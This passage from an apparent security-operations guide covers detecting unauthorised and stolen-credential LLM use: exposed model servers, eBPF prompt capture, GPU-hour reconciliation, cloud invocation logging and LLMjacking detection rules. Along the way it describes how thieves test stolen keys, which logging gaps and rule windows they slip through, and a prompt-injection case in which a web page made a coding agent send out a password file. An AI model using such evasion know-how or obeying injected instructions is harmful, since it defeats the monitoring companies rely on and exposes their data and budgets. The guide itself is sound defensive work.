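Attackers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate output, and roughly three quarters of all requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar details. An alert from Elastic's rule is therefore good evidence that a server is exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model.

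LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a company's requests to several model providers and stores the company's keys for those providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways still using the example administrator key. Anyone who takes over such a gateway may also get the company's provider keys.

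A SOC can test whether its own servers are open by requesting the model list at `/api/tags` on port 11434 from an outside connection, such as a phone hotspot. If a server returns a list, even an empty one, it is open. Analysts should compare the listed models with the inventory, but a match does not prove that no outsider has accessed the server, since a visitor can delete entries.

### Programs that call model providers

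An unapproved script may call a hosted model instead of running one locally. Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) detects DNS lookups of about 35 AI domains by scripting tools such as PowerShell and Python, and by programs in users' folders that lack a trusted signature. Elastic wrote it to find malware that uses language models, but it also finds employees' scripts.

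The rule names node.exe, which runs JavaScript programs, but its exclusions drop every program under "Program Files", where Node.js installs by default. It also lists Amazon's Bedrock service under an address without a region, but real Bedrock addresses usually include one, such as "us-east-1". A company that uses Bedrock should add the regional addresses.

Developers will cause most of the false positives, because many of them use Python to call models for approved work. The list of approved programs and providers helps to identify these cases. If the insurer has approved one Python service on one server, the same lookup from a laptop in the claims department is worth asking about.

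### Programs that read stored keys

Model keys are often stored in plain text, in project files named ".env" or in a cloud tool's credentials file, and attackers look for them there. On 55 of the servers that Rapid7 scanned, model names contained encoded file paths, including paths to password files and AWS settings. On ten of those servers, the paths included one to Ollama's private key. Rapid7 could not tell whether the attackers had read the files.

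To detect this, the SOC lists the files that hold keys, records which programs normally open them and alerts when any other program does. Sysmon does not log ordinary file reads, so on Windows this requires file auditing on those files or an EDR product that records reads. On Linux, the auditd service can watch individual files.

Backup software, virus scanners and search indexers open these files all the time. AI coding agents now also cause false positives, since an agent may read a project's .env file to get a program working. The SOC can exempt known programs by signature and folder, but an attacker who takes over an exempted program would then go unnoticed.

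Many programs receive their keys as environment variables, which the operating system passes to them at launch. A malicious library inside such a program can read those keys from memory without opening a file.

### What EDR products document

The documentation for published rules shows which EDR products supply the necessary records.

| Source of records | Documented use |
|---|---|
| Elastic Defend | Ollama connections from outside; Ollama lookups of unapproved domains; lookups of model providers |
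| CrowdStrike process records | Splunk's search for local runtimes |
| SentinelOne | Elastic's rule for lookups of model providers |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Elastic's rule for AI tools that compile programs |
| Sysmon | Splunk's searches for runtimes and model files; Elastic's rule for lookups of model providers |

Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* rule, in the fourth row, concerns what AI tools do after they start. So does another Elastic rule, which picks out Elastic Defend alerts where an AI tool, such as Ollama, launched the suspicious program. Microsoft's discovery feature for AI agents is closer to an inventory.

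None of these rules comes with a measured true or false positive rate. Splunk's runtime search passes a test on sample data, so it detects at least one known case, but a SOC will have to measure false positives on its own machines.

### Reading prompts inside the TLS library

System calls reveal little about an encrypted prompt, but the program that sends the prompt must have the plain text before encrypting it. Many programs leave the encryption to a shared library such as OpenSSL. They pass the text to SSL_write, which encrypts it, and get decrypted answers from SSL_read.

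Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, present an open-source monitor for AI agents on Linux that attaches eBPF programs to these two functions:

1. The agent passes a prompt to SSL_write, and the eBPF program copies it before encryption.
2. The model's answer arrives in encrypted pieces, and the eBPF program copies each one after SSL_read has decrypted it. AgentSight puts the pieces together.
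3. Other eBPF programs record what the agent and its child processes then do, such as opening files and starting commands.
4. AgentSight links an answer to actions that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or that contain the same file name, address or command.
5. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether it looks suspicious.

In one test, hidden instructions on a web page caused a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. Monitoring increased running time by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks with Claude Code, each run three times.

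Linking a model's answers to actions is harder when an attack unfolds slowly. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight fails when an action is delayed or happens in an unrelated process. The tool presented in the paper labels each model exchange and passes the label to the processes, files and connections that the exchange affects, with an average overhead below 8%.

The probes pose a considerable privacy risk because they copy everything that the chosen program encrypts through the library, which can include customers' files, passwords and the model key. AgentSight's last step sends some of this to another model. The insurer could reasonably trace one service account on a claims server and strip out the keys before storage, but doing the same on every employee's laptop would be much harder to justify.

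Upkeep depends on how each program handles encryption. Go and Java programs usually use their language's own TLS code, so probes on OpenSSL record nothing from them. Other programs contain their own copy of the library, often without the labels that show where its functions begin. Each update can move those functions, so the SOC would have to check after every update that the probes still capture prompts. An intruder with administrator rights can also remove the probes.

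AgentSight filters out events from processes it has not been told to follow, so it is a poor way to discover an unknown script. It is also of little use for most local inference because it captures prompts from encrypted traffic. Ollama normally receives prompts unencrypted, and llama.cpp can take them straight from the keyboard.

### GPU memory and activity

A loaded model occupies memory even when nobody is using it. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 4 gigabytes for its weights, plus some working space. By default, Ollama keeps a model loaded for about five minutes after the last request, and vLLM reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts. Several gigabytes of GPU memory in use for hours on a supposedly idle server is therefore a useful sign of local inference. On workstations, games, video editing and design software can also use this much memory,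 so an alert there should also require a known runtime or model file. NVIDIA's counters don't cover models that run on the CPU or on another company's GPU.

The most familiar activity counter, GPU utilisation, is easy to misread. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the share of time when at least one routine was running on the GPU. *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that a single GPU thread can push a closely related measure to 100%. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes a finer counter, SM activity, which averages over all the processors on the chip. A task that keeps a fifth of them active all day would show about 100% utilisation but 20% SM activity.

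Collecting the basic GPU counters adds little overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) read nine of them once a second without measurably slowing the GPU. It aimed to detect training, but inference monitoring can use the same readings.

Power is also worth logging because it can reveal activity that utilisation readings miss. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a simulated cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts, twice the idle level, while reported utilisation stayed at 0%. An intruder who controls the machine may also falsify the counters, since software on that machine reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by using a separate probe on the GPU's power supply. A data centre that already meters each server's power can use those readings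 for a rougher version of the same check.

### Reconciling GPU-hours

On a shared GPU server, a job scheduler such as Slurm decides who may use which GPU and keeps a record. Comparing that record with the hardware counters can reveal work that nobody scheduled. Suppose a server has 8 GPUs:

| | GPU-hours in one day |
|---|---|
| Available (8 × 24) | 192 |
| Allocated to jobs by the scheduler | 150 |
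| Not allocated (192 − 150) | 42 |
| Busy according to the counters | 171 |
| Busy but unexplained, at least (171 − 150) | 21 |

The 21 hours are a minimum because Slurm's usage reports count the time allocated to jobs, whether or not the jobs used it. If jobs kept their GPUs busy for only 90% of the 150 hours, they account for 135 hours and leave 36 unexplained. The maximum is 42 because only 42 hours were unallocated. Comparing each GPU's counters with its job record minute by minute gives the exact figure. Slurm can also record the measured GPU use of each job, as *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, explains.

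"Busy" should mean the total time the GPU was working. If a script counts every minute with any activity as a full minute, a one-second health check each minute on one GPU adds 24 GPU-hours a day instead of 0.4, and that error alone is larger than the gap.

The analyst should rule out innocent causes before treating the gap as an intrusion:

- The two systems may use different time zones, or the report may assign a job to the day it ended. One job on all 8 GPUs would account for 21 GPU-hours in about 2 hours 38 minutes.
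- Administrators may have tested the hardware outside the scheduler. NVIDIA supplies a load generator, dcgmproftester, for this purpose.
- An approved model server may run permanently without a scheduled job.
- A program may have kept running after its job ended, or a job may have used a GPU that it had not requested.
- The counters may have gaps. NVIDIA's profiling counters return blank values while another tool has them paused, and a script must treat these as missing data, not as zero or as activity.

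Suppose the jobs used all 150 of their GPU-hours. The analyst finds that a job on 4 GPUs ran for 3 hours before midnight but appears in the next day's report, which accounts for 12 GPU-hours. A 15-minute test on all 8 GPUs accounts for another 2. The remaining 7 come from one GPU between 1 a.m. and 8 a.m. NVIDIA's tools can list the processes on a GPU while they are running, and EDR records can show afterwards who started a process, which model file it opened and whether it accepted connections. If the process was vLLM, running under an account missing from the inventory, the SOC has a case to investigate.

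The reconciliation will not catch someone who requests a GPU for an approved training job and uses it to serve a private model, because the scheduler has allocated those hours. The SOC would have to notice the runtime, the model file or the open port.

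## Recording model calls: what to log, where and for how long

Endpoint and GPU records show which programs and machines ran a model, but they contain little about individual calls. For those, a SOC needs an audit log, which records that someone called a model, and an invocation log, which also records the exchange itself. If a thief used the insurer's cloud role, only an invocation log with text could show whether the prompts contained customers' claims, which may determine whether the insurer has to report a data breach.

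### The minimum record

Each field in the record should help with at least one detection.

| Field | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Time | Bursts and use at odd hours; also needed to match calls with sign-in and EDR records |
| Key or role | Which credential leaked, and so which one to revoke |
| End user behind a shared key | One user of a chatbot collecting answers in bulk under the company's key |
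| Source address | A stolen key in use from an unfamiliar network; many accounts behind one address |
| Client software | A script using a key that only the claims service should have |
| Model | First use of an expensive model, or one the company never chose |
| Input and output tokens | Sudden costs; short prompts that repeatedly draw long answers |
| Latency | On a self-hosted server, extra load or a different model from the approved one |
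| Error code | Someone testing which models a key can reach; an exhausted quota |
| Hash or embedding of the prompt | The same prompt, or a reworded version, in many accounts |

The record also needs a request ID so that analysts can join entries from different logs. It should contain an identifier or fingerprint for the key instead of the key itself.

The end user is the hardest field to fill. If the insurer's claims service sends every request under one role, the provider can't tell which employee typed the prompt. The service has to add a user number to each request or write its own log.

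### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

A SOC with several providers will receive these fields under different names. Two open standards define common names, but neither covers every field in the table.

OpenTelemetry is a standard for the performance data that applications produce about themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the requested model, the model that answered, tokens, errors and a conversation ID. A span is a timed record of one operation, so it also gives the latency. Prompts and answers are optional, with a warning that they probably contain personal data. The list has no field for the caller's identity, the caller's address or a prompt hash. (It does have `server.address`, but that is the address of the model service.)

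A company can add the missing fields itself. A more serious limit is that its own applications create these records, so they don't include calls that a thief makes to the provider from a separate script.

The names could still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no release there by 21 August. The conventions still had "Development" status. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the old page is no longer maintained. Tools built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones, so a search may have to cover both.

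The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile adds fields to existing event types. lmodel's *Class*, a reference page on the AI profile, lists three such types: API calls, datastore activity and process activity. OCSF's ordinary API call record already has fields for the caller, source address and result. The profile adds the model and a group of message fields. According to Tenzir, a security-data company, these message fields include token counts, the client application and a session ID. The group has no field for the prompt's text or hash.

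OCSF is therefore the better fit for a SIEM, and OpenTelemetry data can be one of its sources. The maintainers of the two standards have begun working together. For now, a SOC will have to map the fields itself, for example `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` to `prompt_tokens`, and keep the prompt hash in a custom field.

### Amazon Bedrock

According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the CloudTrail audit log records the most common model calls, InvokeModel and Converse, without any setup. The built-in event history covers 90 days. To keep a longer record, a company has to create a trail, which copies events to storage. AWS warns that filtering the history page for events that change something can hide model calls, so an analyst should clear the filters before concluding that there were no calls.

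CloudTrail does not collect some kinds of call by default, including calls to Bedrock agents and all inference through bedrock-mantle, a second Bedrock address that works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools. Both count as "data events", which the customer must switch on and pay for. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that rules filtering on the source `bedrock.amazonaws.com` will miss the bedrock-mantle events, which have the source `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com` and the name CreateInference.

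Invocation logging does not cover bedrock-mantle either, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. On default settings, a thief with a stolen credential that works there could run models without either log recording the calls. CloudTrail would still record a request to list the models, and the charges would appear on the bill.

On the main address, the customer has to enable invocation logging separately for each account and each Region, AWS's name for a group of data centres. If the insurer enables it only in the Region it normally uses, it will not record the text of a thief's calls in any other Region. The log includes requests and answers of up to 100 KB. Longer ones go to separate files in S3, Amazon's storage service, so a search of the main log will not find their text. The SOC should also monitor the logging setting, because an attacker can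 delete it or redirect the logs. The rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) detects both changes.

The invocation log doesn't record the source address or client software, but CloudTrail records both, and an analyst can match the records by request ID. The invocation log does store labels that the caller attaches to a request. If the claims service labels every call with a user number, an unlabelled call under its role probably came from somewhere else. A thief can copy the label format, though, so a labelled call isn't necessarily genuine.

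CloudTrail records two events for each streamed call, one when the call arrives and another when the answer ends, because the number of tokens is unknown until then. Both events have the same name, user and address, and only `eventType` distinguishes them. A rule that ignores this field would count each streamed call twice, or four times if the trail also collects Bedrock data events, because it then receives a second copy of each event. AWS advises counting only events of type `AwsApiCall`.

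### When failed calls looked successful

Detection rules also depend on the provider recording calls consistently. In July 2024, Sysdig's researchers found that Bedrock had changed how it recorded failed calls in CloudTrail.

Attackers with a stolen AWS key sometimes test it by sending a deliberately invalid request, such as one that limits the answer to −1 tokens. AWS returns a permission error if the key has no access to the model, and an error about the token limit if it does. The attacker can therefore check for access without generating an answer.

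Until 8 July, CloudTrail recorded these requests with the error code ValidationException. Brucato (2024) reported in *Bedrock Slip* that after that date the code and message disappeared and the failed calls looked successful. Sysdig told AWS on 17 July, and AWS announced a fix on 9 August.

For about a month, a rule that searched for ValidationException would have missed attackers testing keys in this way. Rules that excluded failed calls to reduce alerts could no longer detect the failures, which Brucato warned could cause numerous false positives. An investigator using CloudTrail alone would also have overestimated how many answers an attacker had obtained.

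Sysdig confirmed the fix on 22 August 2024. A SOC can check the current behaviour in its own account by sending an invalid request from a test role and looking for the error code. The request has to reach AWS. With Converse, Amazon's client software checks some settings locally, and CloudTrail never receives the requests it rejects. Brucato avoided this by putting the invalid value in `additionalModelRequestFields`, which AWS checks on its servers. AWS told Sysdig that this difference was intended. The local check does not give attackers a secret way to test a key, because it returns the same error whatever the key's permissions.

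### Azure

According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, Azure stores no records of individual model calls until the customer creates a diagnostic setting and chooses a destination. It does automatically keep overall measurements and a log of administrative events, such as the creation of a new resource.

*Artificial authentication*, Graeber's analysis for the security firm Red Canary, includes a sample record from October 2024 in Microsoft's "RequestResponse" log category. Despite the category's name, the record contains the lengths of the prompt and answer but not their text. It also contains the model, duration, status code and similar details.

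Graeber also points out that these records don't identify the caller if it used an API key. If three applications share a key, the log doesn't show which one made a call. When a caller signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system, the record includes an identity number. A company that requires Entra ID for every call can therefore investigate any record without that number.

Azure also hides the last octet of the caller's IP address, a limit that appears in Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* too. A logged address such as 172.171.136.** could be any of 256 addresses, so analysts can notice an unfamiliar network but can't identify a single machine from it.

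A gateway can fill most of these gaps. Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* explains that default logging in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, omits inputs and outputs, and that advanced logging requires Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway product. The gateway can record the full address, the client software and which of the company's applications made the request. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* describes a separate gateway log that records token counts and, optionally, text for language models. The log splits messages larger than 32 KB into numbered pieces and accepts requests and responses of up to 2 MB each. Token counts may be missing or wrong if a connection breaks.

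The gateway's general log accepts only 8,192 bytes of a request. An application's standing instructions normally come first and may fill that space, leaving out the user's question. *Log HTTP data*, Palo Alto Networks' setup guide for its AI detection and response product, uses this limit and also tells customers to log the Authorization and Api-key headers. Those headers contain credentials, which should be masked.

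A thief with the model service's own key may be able to bypass the gateway. Network rules that accept calls only from the gateway prevent this, and if the rules fail, comparing logs can reveal the bypass. Graeber recommends that the gateway record the `apim-request-id` header, which matches an ID in Azure's log. If Azure's log contains an ID that the gateway's log does not, the call probably bypassed the gateway.

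These are the main differences between the Bedrock and Azure logs:

| | CloudTrail | Bedrock invocation log | Azure resource log | Azure gateway logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, for most calls to the main address | No | No | No |
| Caller | User or role, and key ID | User or role | Only with Entra ID | Gateway subscription |
| Source address | Yes | No | Partly hidden | Yes |
| Client software | Yes | No | No | If configured |
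| Tokens | Streamed calls only | Yes | Message lengths instead | Yes |
| Error code | Yes | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt and answer | No | Yes | No | If enabled |

### Google Vertex AI and self-hosted models

Vertex AI, Google's model platform, also separates administrative events from data events. According to Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, last updated in 2025, the administrative audit log is always on, but the customer has to enable logging of data events, which can greatly increase volume and cost. Red Canary counts model execution as an administrative event, but Google has generally classed prompts to a model as data access, so a SOC should not assume the default log records them. It can check by sending one prompt from a test account and searching the log for it.

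Vertex AI can also optionally copy requests and responses to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. As on the other clouds, a gateway can add the end user's identity to the records and keep all providers' records in one format.

An organisation that hosts its own model has to create the records itself. Ollama's server log usually has a line for each request with the time, status, duration and address of the caller (or of a proxy in front), but no user or token count. It is usually easier to put a gateway in front of the server, give each application its own key and log the calls there.

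### Full text, metadata or hashes

Suppose a company makes a million calls a day, each with 8 KB of text and 1 KB of metadata (every field except the text and anything derived from it). Over 90 days, it would generate 720 GB of text and 90 GB of metadata.

| What the company keeps | Size for 90 days | Detection value | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 720 GB | Shows what the caller asked and what data left | Contains whatever staff and customers typed |
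| Metadata | 90 GB | Enough for most stolen-key alerts; weak on extraction | Still shows who used a model and when |
| Hash of each prompt (32 bytes) | 3 GB | Finds exact repeats | Fairly safe if the hash uses a secret key |
| Embedding of each prompt (1,024 numbers of 4 bytes) | 369 GB | Finds prompts with similar meanings | Can reveal much of the text |

The full text of calls is cheap enough to keep. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing 720 GB costs about $14 a month, while the calls themselves would cost roughly $10,000 a day at about one cent each, as in the earlier example. Loading data into a SIEM can cost far more than storing it. At an illustrative $3 per gigabyte, loading 8 GB a day costs $720 a month, compared with $90 for 1 GB of metadata a day. The company could therefore send the metadata to the SIEM and put the text in ordinary storage, with the request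 ID linking the two.

Applications with long prompts need much more space. In a sample CloudTrail record from AWS, one streamed call has 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, or about 76 KB of text at four bytes per token. A million such calls a day would take up 6.9 TB over 90 days. Much of that text would be repeated, because chat and coding applications often resend the whole conversation at each step. Storing only the new part of each request would save most of that space.

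A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Identical prompts produce the same hash, but adding a single space changes it completely. Comparing hashes can reveal one extraction prompt copied across 50 accounts, but it misses a template in which each account fills in a different topic. If the SOC knows the template, it can hash the fixed part separately. An ordinary hash also does little to conceal predictable prompts, because someone who suspects that an employee asked about a particular customer could hash likely questions and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

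An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Similar prompts have similar embeddings, which makes embeddings useful as input for extraction detectors. But software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding, so embeddings need the same protection as the prompts.

A company that only calls someone else's model can reasonably log metadata and a keyed hash by default, and keep full text for applications that handle sensitive data or serve the public. A company that sells access has more reason to keep text, because a single extraction prompt can look like an ordinary one in the metadata.

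### How long to keep the records

The retention period should be longer than the longest time a theft is likely to go undiscovered. Suppose a thief starts using a key on 1 March, the invoice arrives on 3 April and the investigation begins on 10 April. If the logs go back 30 days, the earliest records are from 11 March, and the first ten days of the theft are missing, including its origin. With 90 days of logs, the investigators would have records of the whole theft and several weeks of normal use for comparison.

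Text and metadata can be kept for different periods. Keeping text for 30 days (240 GB) and metadata for a year (365 GB) takes 605 GB, less than the 810 GB needed to keep both for 90 days. The company would lose older prompts but could still compare this December's usage with last December's. When an analyst opens a case, the system should copy the relevant text to a case file before the 30 days run out.

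Laws and industry standards can set both upper and lower limits on how long a company keeps its logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so the insurer needs a written reason for its retention period. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, once those rules apply. The payment-card industry's security standard requires a year of audit logs for systems that handle card data. A lawsuit may also oblige a company to preserve records it would otherwise delete. These rules don't necessarily require the full text of every prompt, so the company should ask its lawyers which fields each one covers.

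### Who may read the prompts

Logged prompts can include medical details, passwords and complaints about a manager. Red Canary warns that hijacked models may produce explicit content that is disturbing for analysts to read. Wang recommends that, before turning on text logging, teams decide where to capture text, what to filter out, where to send it, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it.

At the insurer, analysts could work from metadata and request the text of particular calls when an alert justifies it. Someone outside the SOC, such as the data protection officer, would approve each request, and the storage system would log every time someone opened a prompt. A filter should remove keys and passwords before storage. The filter will miss some, so the text store needs at least as much protection as the systems the prompts came from.

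### Contracts that leave nothing to search

Some providers offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. This reduces the damage if someone breaks into the provider, but the provider can't recover the text after a theft. The customer can usually keep its own copy at a gateway. But if a thief takes the customer's key and calls the provider directly, the calls bypass the gateway, and there may be no copy of the prompts. The customer may then have to assume the worst about what the thief sent or obtained.

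A company that sells access also can't search its zero-retention customers' past prompts for a newly discovered extraction template. If the contract allows, it can run its detectors while each request is in memory and keep only the scores and metadata. It should agree with the customer what it may keep before signing, because a keyed hash or an embedding may also count as retained customer data.

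## Detecting inference run with stolen cloud credentials

LLMjacking attackers use genuine credentials, so a single model call in the logs is rarely enough to prove misuse. But attackers usually make other calls first to find out what the credential can do, and most published detection rules are designed to detect those earlier calls.

### The 2024 case

The attack that Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024 began on a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The attackers took cloud credentials from the server and used them to enter the victim's AWS account, where they tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock.

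They tested the credentials with a script that could check access to ten AI services, including OpenAI, Azure and Vertex AI. On Bedrock, they sent the invalid request for −1 tokens because the error message shows whether a key has access to a model. They did this only in Regions that offered Bedrock and ran no ordinary prompts at this stage. They also called `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, which returns the account's settings for saving prompts and answers.

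The script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards requests from many users with keys from a pool. The users never see the keys, so an operator can sell access and replace a key whenever a victim revokes it. According to its documentation, the program won't use an AWS key if logging is on. Sysdig did not trace a sale, but it recorded requests from a client that matched this program, which makes resale likely.

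Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost over $46,000 a day. This is a worst case, calculated from Claude 2's price and quota:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 Regions = $46,080

Later articles often repeat the figure, but no victim in this case received such a bill.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of ten unidentified resellers in a Virginia court. In February 2025, it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139: creators who developed the tools, providers who distributed them and users who generated the forbidden content. That content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary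 by the law firm Akin.

The group took customers' credentials from public sources, as Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada explained in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025). In its complaint, Microsoft describes Azure and Google Cloud versions of the same reverse proxy that Sysdig had found.

### Costs and resale in 2026

Some victims' bills now exceed Sysdig's worst case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Google's Mandiant division handled this year. Some incidents cost the victim over $100,000 in a single day, and total losses reached up to $1 million before the victim revoked access, according to the report's figures as quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

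*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most expensive case. A supplier to a resale service called Jet Night used stolen keys to make over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per call, or 200 times the one-cent call in the earlier example, so the calls must have been very long or used expensive models. The rate was about 17 calls a second, compared with roughly 1,700 in the case CrowdStrike reported, so an alert on the number of calls alone could miss the more expensive attack.

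Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, whereas a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers that the service can only profit by using stolen keys. A low price alone is weak evidence of theft, though, because some sellers use free credits instead of stolen keys. Okta, an identity-management company, found that Poison Claude, a service with 881 users, charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token and advertised that it used new accounts' bonus credits. Okta puts typical discounts in this market at 70% to 90% off subscription prices.

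Other resellers don't need cloud credentials. Techzine reports that Operation Bizarre Bazaar produced 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. The operation mainly affected self-hosted models, so the checks for open model servers are more useful against it than the cloud rules below.

### How thieves test keys now

Attackers test leaked keys quickly. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) reports an experiment in which the security firm Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Attackers first tried a key after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who collected 53 decoy keys from fake servers and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft.

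The test itself has also changed. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, analyses a script that works through a list of stolen AWS keys:

1. It calls `GetCallerIdentity` to find out which account and user the key belongs to.
2. It calls `ListFoundationModels` in each chosen Region.
3. It sends the prompt "ping" through Converse, usually to a cheap model, and limits the answer to four tokens.
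4. If the call succeeds, it can check how much promotional credit the account has.

This request is valid, so it produces no error that could trigger a detection rule. It also costs almost nothing, and Markovic reports that another group's tiny test requests stayed below the victim's alert thresholds.

Attackers may not use a stolen key heavily until weeks after it leaks. In a 2024 experiment by the security firm Permiso, described by SC Media, AWS sent a warning on the day the key appeared on GitHub, but the hijackers' calls reached the thousands only about six weeks later. By then AWS had applied its quarantine policy for leaked keys, but the policy did not yet block Bedrock calls. AWS added several of the relevant calls to the policy in October 2024. Because such a warning can arrive before the costs do, it should go directly to the SOC rather than sit in the mailbox of whoever opened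 the account.

In *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, Constantin (2026) reports that 88% of the leaked credentials researchers tested still worked, and that 768 keys gave full control of an account.

### Listing models, then calling one

A long-term AWS access key belongs to a user, begins with "AKIA" and works until someone disables it. A program that runs under a role gets temporary credentials instead. Most production applications on Bedrock use roles, so a long-term key is rarely used to list the available models and then call one. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* detects this sequence.

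| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Log source | CloudTrail events from `bedrock.amazonaws.com` |
| First event | A successful `ListFoundationModels` call with a key that begins with AKIA |
| Second event | A successful InvokeModel or Converse call, streamed or not, with the same key |
| Time window | 15 minutes from the first event to the second |
| Schedule | Every 10 minutes, over the last 30 minutes of records |
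| Severity | High, with a risk score of 73 |
| Known false positives | Developers trying out models with long-term keys |

The 30-minute search can miss some sequences if CloudTrail records take more than 5 minutes to reach the SIEM. In the slowest case, the thief calls a model 15 minutes after listing, and the next search runs 10 minutes after the record of that call arrives, which takes up 25 of the 30 minutes. A company with slower logs should search a longer period.

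McCloskey's script would trigger this rule with its first successful "ping", before the expensive calls begin. Several other methods would not:

- The invalid request from 2024 does not match because both calls must succeed. Sysdig published a separate rule for InvokeModel calls that fail with a ValidationException. It will also catch developers' mistakes, and it omits Converse.
- One of the attackers in Entro's experiment checked for models with nine `GetFoundationModelAvailability` calls instead of listing them.
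- A thief can list the models with one key and call them with another, or wait 16 minutes between the two.
- A thief who takes on a role gets temporary credentials, which don't begin with AKIA.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack in which the intruder used 19 identities, counting each session under a role separately, and changed IP address with every request. Elastic's rule links calls by key, so it would still work if an intruder changed IP address, but not if they switched identities between listing models and calling them. A SOC could instead group events by account, but this would produce more false positives where many developers share an account.

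### Calls from several Regions

Quotas generally apply to each Region separately, so a thief can get more use from a key by calling models in several Regions. Datadog's rule *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* detects long-term keys used this way. Datadog extended the rule to temporary credentials in December 2024 and to Bedrock's own long-term keys in October 2025, so it covers more kinds of credential than Elastic's. But the Datadog rule's description mentions only InvokeModel, and McCloskey, who writes for Datadog, advises monitoring Converse as well.

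AWS can also spread a customer's calls over several Regions to increase capacity. CloudTrail then records the destination in the `inferenceRegion` field. A SOC writing its own rule should count the Regions in `awsRegion`, which records where the caller sent the request, or this legitimate feature will cause false positives.

The insurer runs its claims model in one Region, so it could alert on any successful call in another Region. A company with customers on three continents would first need a list of the Regions each application uses.

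### First use of a model

After finding that logging was off, the intruder in the November 2025 attack called nine models, including an image generator, from several developers. Calls to models that nobody in the account uses are a red flag, according to Brucato and Clark.

A SOC can detect inference run with stolen cloud credentials by keeping a list of every account and model pair seen in the last 90 days and alerting on new pairs. It should also watch for new model subscriptions. Some models require the customer to accept terms in AWS Marketplace, and in a FortiGuard Labs case republished by Red Sky Alliance, the attacker created a new user and subscribed it to models before calling them. Those subscription events come from `agreement-marketplace.amazonaws.com`, so a search limited to Bedrock events would miss them.

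Advice differs on how seriously to take such an alert. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident. In several of its cases, the victim had never used the service before. FortiGuard Labs advises acting on first use only when a second signal accompanies it, such as a new identity, an unfamiliar address or a run of denied requests.

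The right choice depends on how often the company's staff try new models. In an account that has never used AI, one call is enough to justify waking an analyst. In a software company where 200 developers try each new release, alerting on one call would produce dozens of false alarms, so the second signal is necessary.

### Changes to invocation logging

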